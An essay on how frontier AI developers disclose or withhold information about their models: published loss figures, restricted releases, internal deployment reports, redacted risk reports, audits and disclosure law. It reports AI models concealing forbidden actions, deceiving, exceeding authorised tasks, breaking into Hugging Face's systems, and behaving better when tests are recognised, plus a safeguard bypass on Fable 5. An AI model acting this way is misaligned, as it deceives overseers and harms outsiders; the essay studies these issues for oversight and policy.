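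A rival could use the same evidence to decide to spend more of its budget on pretraining. It could also see that OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, well below the 0.761 of GPT-6.2 Astra. But the record doesn't show how OpenAI made the improvements. A rival also can't easily compare the figures with its own, because developers test on different data and divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz treated this difficulty as a problem for regulators who might want a common measure, but it also reduced how much OpenAI lost to rivals by publishing.

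Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for publishing its figures despite the real disadvantage of doing so, and called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. Anthropic did so on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised Pachocki's article and said he was "responding in kind". The table shows some of the figures, as 机器之心 reported them. The capability score is Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and a higher score is better.

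| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Rivals now know that Anthropic's best internal model scores 6.9 points higher than its best released one, a larger gap than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Governments and the public know it too, and they have good reason to care, because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research long before outsiders can test it.

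Kaplan also used OpenAI's record to criticise Pachocki's proposal. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on the capability index, because reinforcement learning after pretraining had made o1 much better at reasoning. A limit based on loss alone would not distinguish between them. Outsiders could not have checked this objection against OpenAI's models before the company published its figures.

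The exchange looks a little like the process that Grossman and Milgrom described. OpenAI reported good news, and people then noticed Anthropic's silence. Both companies also wanted to influence any common limits, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so it had reason to show investors that its models were still improving. Whatever their motives, the two companies disclosed a long-guarded secret when their models were more capable than ever. They could do this because a measure of progress is much less useful to a rival than the method behind it. Neither company published its architecture or training data alongside the figures.

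### What a share sale makes public

Anthropic disclosed other facts because the law required it to. The company filed to go public on October 26, 2026, and a company that sells shares to the American public must describe its finances, its main risks and who controls it.

Competitors and suppliers can use the information in a company's accounts. A rival can learn how fast the company is growing, and a cloud provider can learn how much the company depends on rented computing power. A company free to choose would probably keep much of this to itself.

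Anthropic accepted that its filings would help rivals because it wanted access to public investors, and a rival that wants the same access must make the same kinds of disclosure. The law limits what rivals learn by generally letting companies black out sensitive contract terms that investors don't need, and it doesn't make them publish source code or training recipes. These filings describe the business, not the models, but they show that a frontier developer will give its rivals useful information when it gets enough in return.

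### A rule for every company

A disclosure rule can also help companies that would each prefer to stay silent. Suppose two developers are deciding whether to publish reports on their models' failures. A developer that publishes loses 3 units, because its rival can use the report to win customers. It gains 4 units from reading its rival's report, which helps it avoid an expensive accident. The table gives one developer's total.

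| | Rival publishes | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes | 1 | −3 |
| Developer stays silent | 4 | 0 |

The developer is 3 units better off staying silent, whatever its rival does. Both developers reason this way, so both end up with 0, although each would have 1 if they both published. A rule that makes both publish leaves each better off, and it works without their models becoming any less capable. The developers could also take turns publishing voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their loss figures, but either could stop as soon as it had bad news.

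Some disclosures only move customers from one company to another. A rule requiring them doesn't benefit the companies as a group, and it hurts the leader because rivals have the most to learn from its disclosures. The case for the rule then depends on what users and the public gain. Wan and colleagues didn't expect market forces to make companies more open about many of the topics they keep most secret, including training data and computation, and thought governments should consider intervening.

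A rule also has to cover the right companies. California's and New York's frontier-model laws set a threshold of 10^26 training operations, according to 机器之心, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25.

Foreign rivals are harder to include in the rule. Suppose a company abroad reads both developers' failure reports, publishes nothing itself, and uses what it learns to take 2 units of business from each. Each developer then ends up with −1 instead of 1 and would be better off without the rule. A government can apply the rule to everyone who sells in its market, but it has little power over a foreign developer that only posts its weights online.

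The competitive risk depends on what companies must publish. Foreign developers can use a published training method to catch up, whereas reading about an accident may help them avoid causing the same one, which could benefit people everywhere. A government worried about foreign competition could therefore require companies to publish test results and failures, but ask to see training methods only in confidence.

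## Models that developers withheld or restricted

A developer may restrict a model for several reasons at once. Attackers could misuse it, rivals could copy it, and scarcity may make customers want it more. A developer can also restrict access to a model and still disclose a great deal about it.

### GPT-2's four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it had trained on text from about 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a news story plausibly for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper about the model but released only the smallest version and withheld the training data and code. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again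 in six months.

OpenAI then released larger versions one at a time. The table's last column comes from a survey in which Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found the model's writing.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score published |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

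Between releases, OpenAI tracked how close other groups were to building a similar model and searched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. OpenAI also tested how well software could recognise GPT-2's text. Its own detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI let four outside research organisations study the full model early, and one of them, the Middlebury Institute, found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda.

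The survey helped OpenAI decide to release the full model. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher on credibility than the August version, compared with a gain of 0.65 in the step before, so it would give a propagandist little that the August version didn't. OpenAI could not have known this in February, and the staged release produced the evidence that justified releasing the full model.

The original fear may still have had some basis despite these results. OpenAI could watch public forums, but a government propaganda office would not have discussed its plans there. The delay gave less protection than it seemed to, because two students at Brown University had already released their own copy of the full model in August. Machine-written spam and fake reviews became common later, with much better models.

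Developers would have little reason to withhold GPT-2 today, because far stronger models are free to download. A developer can therefore lift a restriction on one model even as models in general improve.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. In the company's tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turned them into working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic decided not to offer it to the public, largely for this reason. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. These organisations soon found flaws much faster than volunteers could repair them.

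The system card has about 245 pages, roughly twice as many as the Claude Opus 4 card from a year earlier. It is also slightly longer than the card for Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model from the same month. It was the first card Anthropic had published for a model it did not put on general sale. Anthropic said it wanted to document the model and learn from it while developing later models for the public and the safeguards they would need.

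Anthropic spent about 90 pages of the card on whether the model behaves as intended, and almost 40 on whether it might have experiences or interests that matter morally. The section on hacking, the main reason for the restriction, takes up seven pages, although Anthropic gave more detail in a separate technical post. The account of training data and process fills about a page. The card continued the trend in earlier ones of covering the model's behavior at much greater length and saying very little about how Anthropic built it.

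Some of the contents are unflattering. Anthropic reported rare cases in which the model did something clearly forbidden, and even rarer ones in which it seemed to hide what it had done. It also disclosed mistakes, found late in testing, that could have led it to underestimate the model. Many of its objective tests had become too easy, so it relied more on staff impressions and trends it called "highly noisy".

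Anthropic withheld the model on its own judgment. It stated in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, did not require it to do so. Under the policy, it had assessed four threats, none of which was hacking: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developer's wishes, and automated research that moves dangerously fast. It judged that catastrophic risk remained low overall, and that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even with a general release.

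OpenAI handled similar abilities differently. A week after Anthropic's announcement, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer security tasks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to focus less on limiting what models can do and more on checking who uses them. It planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. The British AI Security Institute found that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured, yet OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public.

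This comparison suggests Anthropic had some choice about how many people to admit. The comparison is imperfect because the two models differed in ability and Anthropic hadn't finished the safeguards it wanted for a public version. Unfinished safeguards are a temporary reason to restrict a model, and in this case that reason didn't last long.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable

Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the public form, Claude Fable 5, as a version of Mythos with cybersecurity tasks blocked. Anthropic passed requests for help with these tasks, and with certain biology questions, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The other form, Mythos 5, was the same model with some of the safeguards removed.

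Anthropic offered Mythos 5 as an upgrade to Mythos Preview and planned to admit more users through a broader vetting programme. For both new models, Anthropic charged $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output, under half of what Mythos Preview had cost. Anthropic kept the two-part arrangement for later versions, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

Most people therefore waited nine weeks for most of the model's abilities, and its hacking abilities stayed restricted. In October, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 made some of those hacking abilities publicly available. Like Mythos Preview, it could use software patches to develop attacks.

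### Other restrictions in 2026

Anthropic's two-part release lasted three days before the US government intervened. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent the company a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic cut off everyone's access because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

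Anthropic gave its account that evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government how to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known, and said that other public models could find them without any workaround. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

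The government's side is harder to judge. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted soon afterwards that officials had not published the order, the reason for it, or its legal basis. The department often sends private letters of this kind about chip sales to China, but had never used one so broadly. Some people suspected that officials were singling Anthropic out, since the Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, but outsiders could not test this without seeing the order or the government's reasons.

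The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Anthropic said a new filter blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, according to the Free Press Journal. It also said government testers had found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear why all users had to lose the model for almost three weeks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not obvious which changes persuaded officials.

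OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) put all three models in the family at the company's "High" level for hacking risk and for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI had concluded that its safeguards were good enough to offer the models widely.

The next model, GPT-6 Astra, may have reached a higher level called "Critical". A model is at this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and arranged for government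 agencies and safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed the release.

OpenAI released Astra broadly on September 3, less than four weeks after the warning. By then it had confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and had strengthened protections against harmful hacking. After the release, OpenAI (2026) kept adding material to the system card, including results from updated alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In this case, the model's danger rating rose, and the public learned about the danger before anyone outside OpenAI could buy the model.

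OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its plan to release the model in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

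On November 5 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model for finding flaws and building attacks to test defences. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small group of approved customers could use it at first, because of the harm it could do if misused. OpenAI planned to give the rest of its most trusted security customers access within weeks. Its announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, linked to a published system card.

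| Model and month | Who decided | Who lost or did not get access | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Everyone except selected defenders | A system card of about 245 pages |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department | Foreign nationals under the order; in practice all customers | Anthropic's account, but not the government's reasons |
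| GPT-5.6, summer | OpenAI, at the government's request | The general public, at first | A system card |
| GPT-6 Astra, August | OpenAI | The public, until September 3 | A warning in August, then a system card |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Everyone outside the company | The reason, in general terms |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November | OpenAI | Everyone except approved security customers | A system card |

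Developers published system cards for the models that at least some outsiders could use. The public learned much less about GPT-6.1 Astra, which never had outside customers, and about the government's reasons in June. GPT-6 Cyber is better at hacking than Astra and still had a system card, so capability doesn't explain this pattern.

"Restricted" also has two meanings in the table. In June, people lost access to a model they were already using. The public lost nothing when GPT-6 Cyber was restricted to specialists. Security workers had complained that ordinary models refused too many legitimate requests, and this model gave some of them fewer refusals. Google similarly offered vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual limits on hacking tasks.

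### Danger as a selling point

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. Some researchers accused OpenAI of holding back GPT-2 for publicity, and the potential rewards are far larger now. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI cybersecurity would almost double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth cybersecurity model of the year, and the company had recently hired a chief revenue officer from that industry. A developer can also charge a high price for a restricted model, as happened with Mythos Preview.

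Restricting a model also costs the company sales to everyone it turns away, and rivals can win those customers. The loss is smaller if the model is expensive to run and the company is short of chips, because it couldn't have served everyone anyway. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as marketing, because the company then couldn't sell the model, and reports that a model deceives people would attract few customers.

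Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives mixed evidence on whether the company publishes results to make its model sound dangerous. The card reports that the model concealed its actions, which is embarrassing but also makes the model sound formidable. It also includes disappointing results that a company with only that motive would have had little reason to publish. The model did worse than two of its predecessors on a test of evading the checks that DNA companies make on orders, and when biologists used it to help plan a catastrophic attack, every plan had critical shortcomings.

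A company that wants publicity may still be telling the truth, so its motive doesn't show how dangerous its model is. But the motive does make a restriction weaker evidence of danger, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 30 of 100 new models are too dangerous for general release, and developers restrict 24 of them. If developers also restrict 14 of the 70 safe models to attract attention, 24 of the 38 restricted models are dangerous, or 63%. If attention becomes more valuable and they restrict 35 safe models, the share drops to 24 of 59, or 41%.

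Suppose outside testers examine those 59 models and flag 90% of the dangerous ones, along with 10% of the safe ones by mistake. They would flag about 22 dangerous models and 3 or 4 safe ones, so a flagged model would have an 86% chance of being dangerous. When companies profit from claiming that a model is dangerous, a restriction alone is weak evidence that it is, but an independent test can restore most of the lost confidence.

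### Checking a model that few people can use

Outsiders can't repeat a company's tests on a model it won't let them use. In February 2019, readers had to judge GPT-2 from its smallest version and from samples that OpenAI had selected. They could test the full model nine months later, when OpenAI released it for anyone to download.

People outside Anthropic had more evidence about Mythos Preview from the start. Anthropic gave the model to several external groups, including government organisations, which tested it for risks involving hacking, loss of human control, weapons and harmful manipulation. The AI Security Institute's results support the claim of a large increase in hacking ability. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox and outside firms' reviews of Anthropic's scans of open-source software gave further evidence that the company's models were finding real flaws.

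Claims about hacking are unusually easy to check because a programmer can confirm a flaw without using the model that found it. OpenAI said that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 serious new flaws in Firefox and built working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The people who maintain Firefox and Linux can tell whether such reports are real. Claims about deception are harder to check. To find out whether GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people more often, an outsider would need either the model or detailed records of its tests.

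The outside evidence has limits. Anthropic chose the partners that could use Mythos Preview, and at first they had to keep their findings within the programme. A tester that depends on a company for access may also hesitate to criticise it, and a government may not publish what its testers find. The general release of Fable 5 didn't solve the problem, because Anthropic blocked the abilities that had led it to withhold Mythos Preview.

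Outside tests are also better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that a developer was right to restrict it. To decide whether to restrict a model, a company has to weigh the harm attackers would do with it against the help defenders would lose without it, and judge how well its safeguards would work. Anthropic's objection to the June order was about whether the restriction was justified. It argued that the reported bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, though it didn't deny that Fable 5 was capable.

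A developer could make its decision easier to check by stating in advance what would end the restriction. Anthropic tied the wider release to better safeguards and released a public version once it had them. If it had also published the test results those safeguards needed to achieve, outsiders could have judged whether nine weeks was too long or too short. Publishing a required pass rate would tell an attacker little about how to defeat the safeguards.

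### Models used only inside a company

Employees often use a new model before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the company published the system card. Anthropic was worried that the model might damage the company's systems, so it held a 24-hour review beforehand, which it had never done before. The staff later estimated that the model made them four times as productive on average.

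An unreleased model can write code for its successor, generate training data and help run safety tests, so an undetected fault could spread to later models. It can also harm outsiders directly, as in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that OpenAI had meant to be internal. Anyone who stole an unreleased model might gain abilities that nobody else had prepared for.

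In a 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues proposed what developers should disclose about the models they deploy internally. They defined an internally deployed model by the work it does, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's main computing systems. Earlier researchers had counted only models that no outsider could use. Charnock and colleagues thought this too narrow, because a public model can do the same sensitive work inside the company, often with more freedom and access than customers would give it.

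They wanted each developer to publish a general summary and give the details to regulators or trusted auditors. The table gives examples from their four categories.

| Category | What the public would learn | What regulators or auditors would also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on a few benchmarks and broad differences from public models | How much computing power goes to internal models |
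| Use | The kinds of tasks the models do | Where they work in the training process, and how long they run without human direction |
| Safeguards | A general account of monitoring and testing | How particular filters work, and weaknesses found in tests |
| Governance | Prohibited uses and how staff can report problems | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

Charnock and colleagues knew that companies might not answer every question, so they chose four for companies to answer first. A developer would say which worrying behaviors it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. They acknowledged that the share of changes reviewed could reveal gaps in oversight and might belong only in a private report.

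If these disclosures revealed that a company had shifted a lot of computing power to internal research, a rival might speed up its own research. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only rough or relative figures and giving exact ones to regulators. Companies might also examine themselves less carefully if they had to publish whatever they found. Keeping some reviews confidential would reduce that problem, but outsiders would then know less about the companies with the weakest practices.

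Companies have already published some of this information without obvious harm. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic has disclosed its 24-hour review. OpenAI's August warning about Astra described an unreleased model's abilities, the new security measures and the work OpenAI had paused, without explaining how to attack anything. These examples support the view that companies can share the main facts while keeping the details private, but they come from only two cooperative companies, so they don't show how well a general rule would work.

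Charnock and colleagues preferred regular reports to sections in a system card, because a card appears only when a company releases a model. They proposed a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changed how it used its internal models. The second condition matters because such a change can come soon after a report. If a company had filed a report on February 23, the day before its staff began using a model like Mythos Preview, a fixed 90-day schedule would not have required another until May 24, almost seven weeks after Anthropic announced the model. But a significant change is hard to define, since internal models change constantly and the company would decide what counts.

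California's law already requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't specify what they should report about how they use the models. Charnock and colleagues hoped their list would fill that gap. They did not estimate how much staff time the reports would take, though they expected most of the work to be in setting up the process.

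They also recognised that a developer could understate its risks when nobody else can examine the model. They thought companies had little incentive to mislead, because a false report would leave a written record that regulators could use later. That is optimistic, since regulators can use the record only after learning that the report was false, perhaps from a leak or an accident. Direct inspection is a better safeguard. A researcher at METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. For a May 2026 report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test their most capable internal models. California's law doesn't directly require them to do so again.

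## Telling fewer people more: auditors, governments and disclosure law

Information that would be dangerous to publish can be much safer to share with a few people who agree to keep it secret. An auditor can study a weak filter without telling attackers about it, and an official can learn how a developer trained a model without telling its rivals. Developers may be able to disclose more as their models improve if the audience is small enough.

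Some danger remains, because people leak secrets and spies steal them. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year. If *n* people know it, the chance of exposure is

1 − 0.9999^*n*

or about 0.2% for 20 people and 9.5% for 1,000. If publishing the secret would do 1,000 units of harm, telling only 20 people would do about 2 units of expected harm, so their review is worthwhile if it does more good than that. Most information about tests and safeguards would probably qualify. A working method for making a pandemic virus might not, because publishing it could do millions of units of harm.

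A developer's staff usually know its secrets already. If each person who can read a document independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it, adding 20 outside reviewers to 1,000 employees raises the chance of a leak only from 9.5% to 9.7%.

### How a redacted risk report works

Anthropic publishes redacted risk reports and shows the full text to selected readers. Each report sets out the company's argument about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, these reports go further than system cards because they assess overall risk and explain why the company decided to continue.

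Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released with Claude Mythos Preview in April, assesses whether the model might act on its own in ways that lead to serious harm later. It considers six ways this could happen, such as the model hiding flaws in code or corrupting its successors' training data. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but higher than for earlier models. It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security, and said this standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models.

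Anthropic removed passages that could have helped people misuse a model. It also removed commercially sensitive passages that it thought would benefit the public too little to justify publishing them. Footnotes mark the gaps. In one, attached to a discussion of whether the good record of earlier models is evidence about Mythos Preview, Anthropic says only that it removed some content to protect intellectual property.

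Anthropic's technical employees, including an internal team that challenges the company's safety arguments, can read the full text. Anthropic also planned to show it to some outside reviewers. It asks both the internal team and the outside reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate, so a company that hid bad news by calling it a trade secret would risk having an outsider point this out.

### METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report

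METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier risk report in this way. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview. On February 11, Anthropic sent METR a draft that included five passages Anthropic planned to remove. METR asked more than two dozen questions about the draft.

METR judged the redactions on four criteria: their scope, the stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four of the passages as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR found the labels mostly accurate, though one of the four was commercially sensitive without being intellectual property. It thought that publishing any of the five in full would do Anthropic some harm and teach the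 public little about the risk, but that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. METR (2025) had likewise found the redactions in a pilot report justified on balance.

Some of the most useful private information had never been in the report. Anthropic told METR that a scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, although a basic human check of those tasks found nothing worse than in the rest. It also said that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had methodological problems and probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

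The public learned both of these private facts from METR, but METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have put each one in its report. Footnotes marking where a company removed a passage can't show readers what the company never wrote down.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it had two major objections to the evidence. The model might behave better when it recognizes a test, which would make behavioral tests less reliable. Anthropic had also given little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

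Anthropic's report said that none of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But at first, three had called this likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. The original answers were in the public system card, so METR needed expertise and time to make this criticism, but not secret information.

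Anthropic revised the report by March 3 in response to the review, and METR then withdrew two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what changed.

METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Reviewers have no such evidence for a model that few people can use, so private review may be weakest for the models that developers restrict most.

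Reviewers with private access can still criticise a developer's report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another section of an Anthropic risk report, on the danger of models automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low but said the report didn't give enough evidence to show it. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

Outside review isn't routine either. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, to request outside review of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust hadn't requested a review of the August report.

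### What auditors need to see

Many outside testers can only send a model requests and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains why this tells them too little. If a model misbehaves once in every 10,000 requests, an auditor who sends 3,000 has only a 26% chance of seeing it happen. If all 3,000 answers are acceptable, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the model misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 similar requests. The result is even weaker evidence if the model detects that it is being tested.

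Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have "white-box" access as well, which lets them examine a model's weights and internal calculations, and retrain the model. An auditor can use those calculations to search for inputs that defeat a safeguard, rather than guess at them. Brief retraining can show whether a model still has a dangerous ability that its developer trained it not to use. Auditors also need the developer's code, data, documents and internal test results, since METR, for example, could not have learned about the failed scan by questioning the model.

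These methods can also miss problems, because researchers still understand only part of what happens inside a large model. But the case for deeper access gets stronger as models improve, because a model that recognises tests better can more easily pass a superficial one.

Auditors can study a model without taking a copy of its weights. Under structured access, a developer lets someone use a model through controls that limit what they can do with it or copy from it. The auditor might run approved experiments on the developer's servers, or work at its offices on a computer with no internet connection. A contract can add legal penalties for leaks.

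For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested four companies' internal models and could read the models' written reasoning. It wrote a private report for each company and a public one about all four. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but METR said they had no editorial control. Readers can't see the missing evidence, but METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

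*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposed extending audits from single models to whole companies. Brundage runs an institute that promotes such audits. The paper argued that publishing more can't replace auditing, because some safety details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. It described four levels of assurance, ranging from a limited audit over a fixed period to continuous checks that should be able to detect a company trying to deceive its auditors. It recommended the lowest level for all frontier developers. For the leading developers, it recommended the second level as a near-term goal, with more access for auditors and less reliance on the company's word.

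METR's review of Opus 4.6 relied heavily on documents and answers that Anthropic chose to provide, so it could not have ruled out deliberate deception. A stricter audit would need more of the company's records and more people to read them, and each extra reader slightly raises the chance of a leak.

### Committing to a finding without revealing it

A developer can also keep a finding secret now and let everyone check it later by publishing its hash, the short fingerprint that Anthropic already uses for software flaws. A SHA-256 hash is always 64 characters long, and a tiny change to the file changes the hash completely. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

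1. The developer writes the full finding and adds a long string of random characters.
2. It computes the hash and publishes it somewhere with a trustworthy date.
3. When secrecy is no longer necessary, it publishes the finding and the random characters.
4. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare the two.

The random characters stop people from guessing a short finding. If the only possible findings were "safe" and "unsafe", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. With 128 random bits added, they would have to try up to 2^128 versions of each.

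A developer could use the same method for a redacted report by publishing a separate hash of each redacted passage. An auditor could then confirm that it had read the passages the developer had committed to, and the developer could later release one passage without releasing the others.

A matching hash proves only that a report existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. It doesn't show whether the report is true or what it leaves out, and it doesn't force the developer to publish the report. A developer could also publish hashes of 20 predictions and reveal only the one that came true, unless it had to list all its hashes in one public place.

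A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model got a particular score on a test without revealing the model, though the proof takes far more computing than running the test. People still need an expert who has seen the test to judge whether it was a good one, because the proof can't show that.

### Disclosure law in California, New York and Europe

Three sets of rules already divide information between the public and officials. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place most of their duties on developers that train models with over 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The table covers the code's rules for the most capable models.

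| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of its risk assessment | Much the same as in California | Summaries of the framework and model reports, if needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
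| What only officials get | Incident reports, usually within 15 days; regular summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours; similar summaries | The full framework and model reports; incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
| What developers may remove from public versions | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same as in California | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
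| Whether they must explain the removals | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | No specific duty |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |

California requires developers to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the full text for five years. It doesn't require them to send the removed text to the state, so officials might see it only if they investigate. A published hash would let officials confirm that the developer hadn't since rewritten the text.

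The EU does nearly the reverse. Its AI Office receives the full framework and model reports, unless national security law requires a developer to remove something, while the public may get only a short summary. A developer doesn't have to publish even the summary for a model as safe as one it has already assessed. The EU code also generally calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, whereas SB 53 requires developers only to say how far they used outside evaluators.

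New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendments dropped the ban, reduced the fines and aligned most of the text with California's law. The New York law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the reports.

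Public documents let outsiders help with enforcement. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with a high hacking risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The group could check OpenAI's conduct against its framework only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's risk rating.

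After a series of AI security incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that voluntary reports had not been enough. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more information about the models companies use internally.

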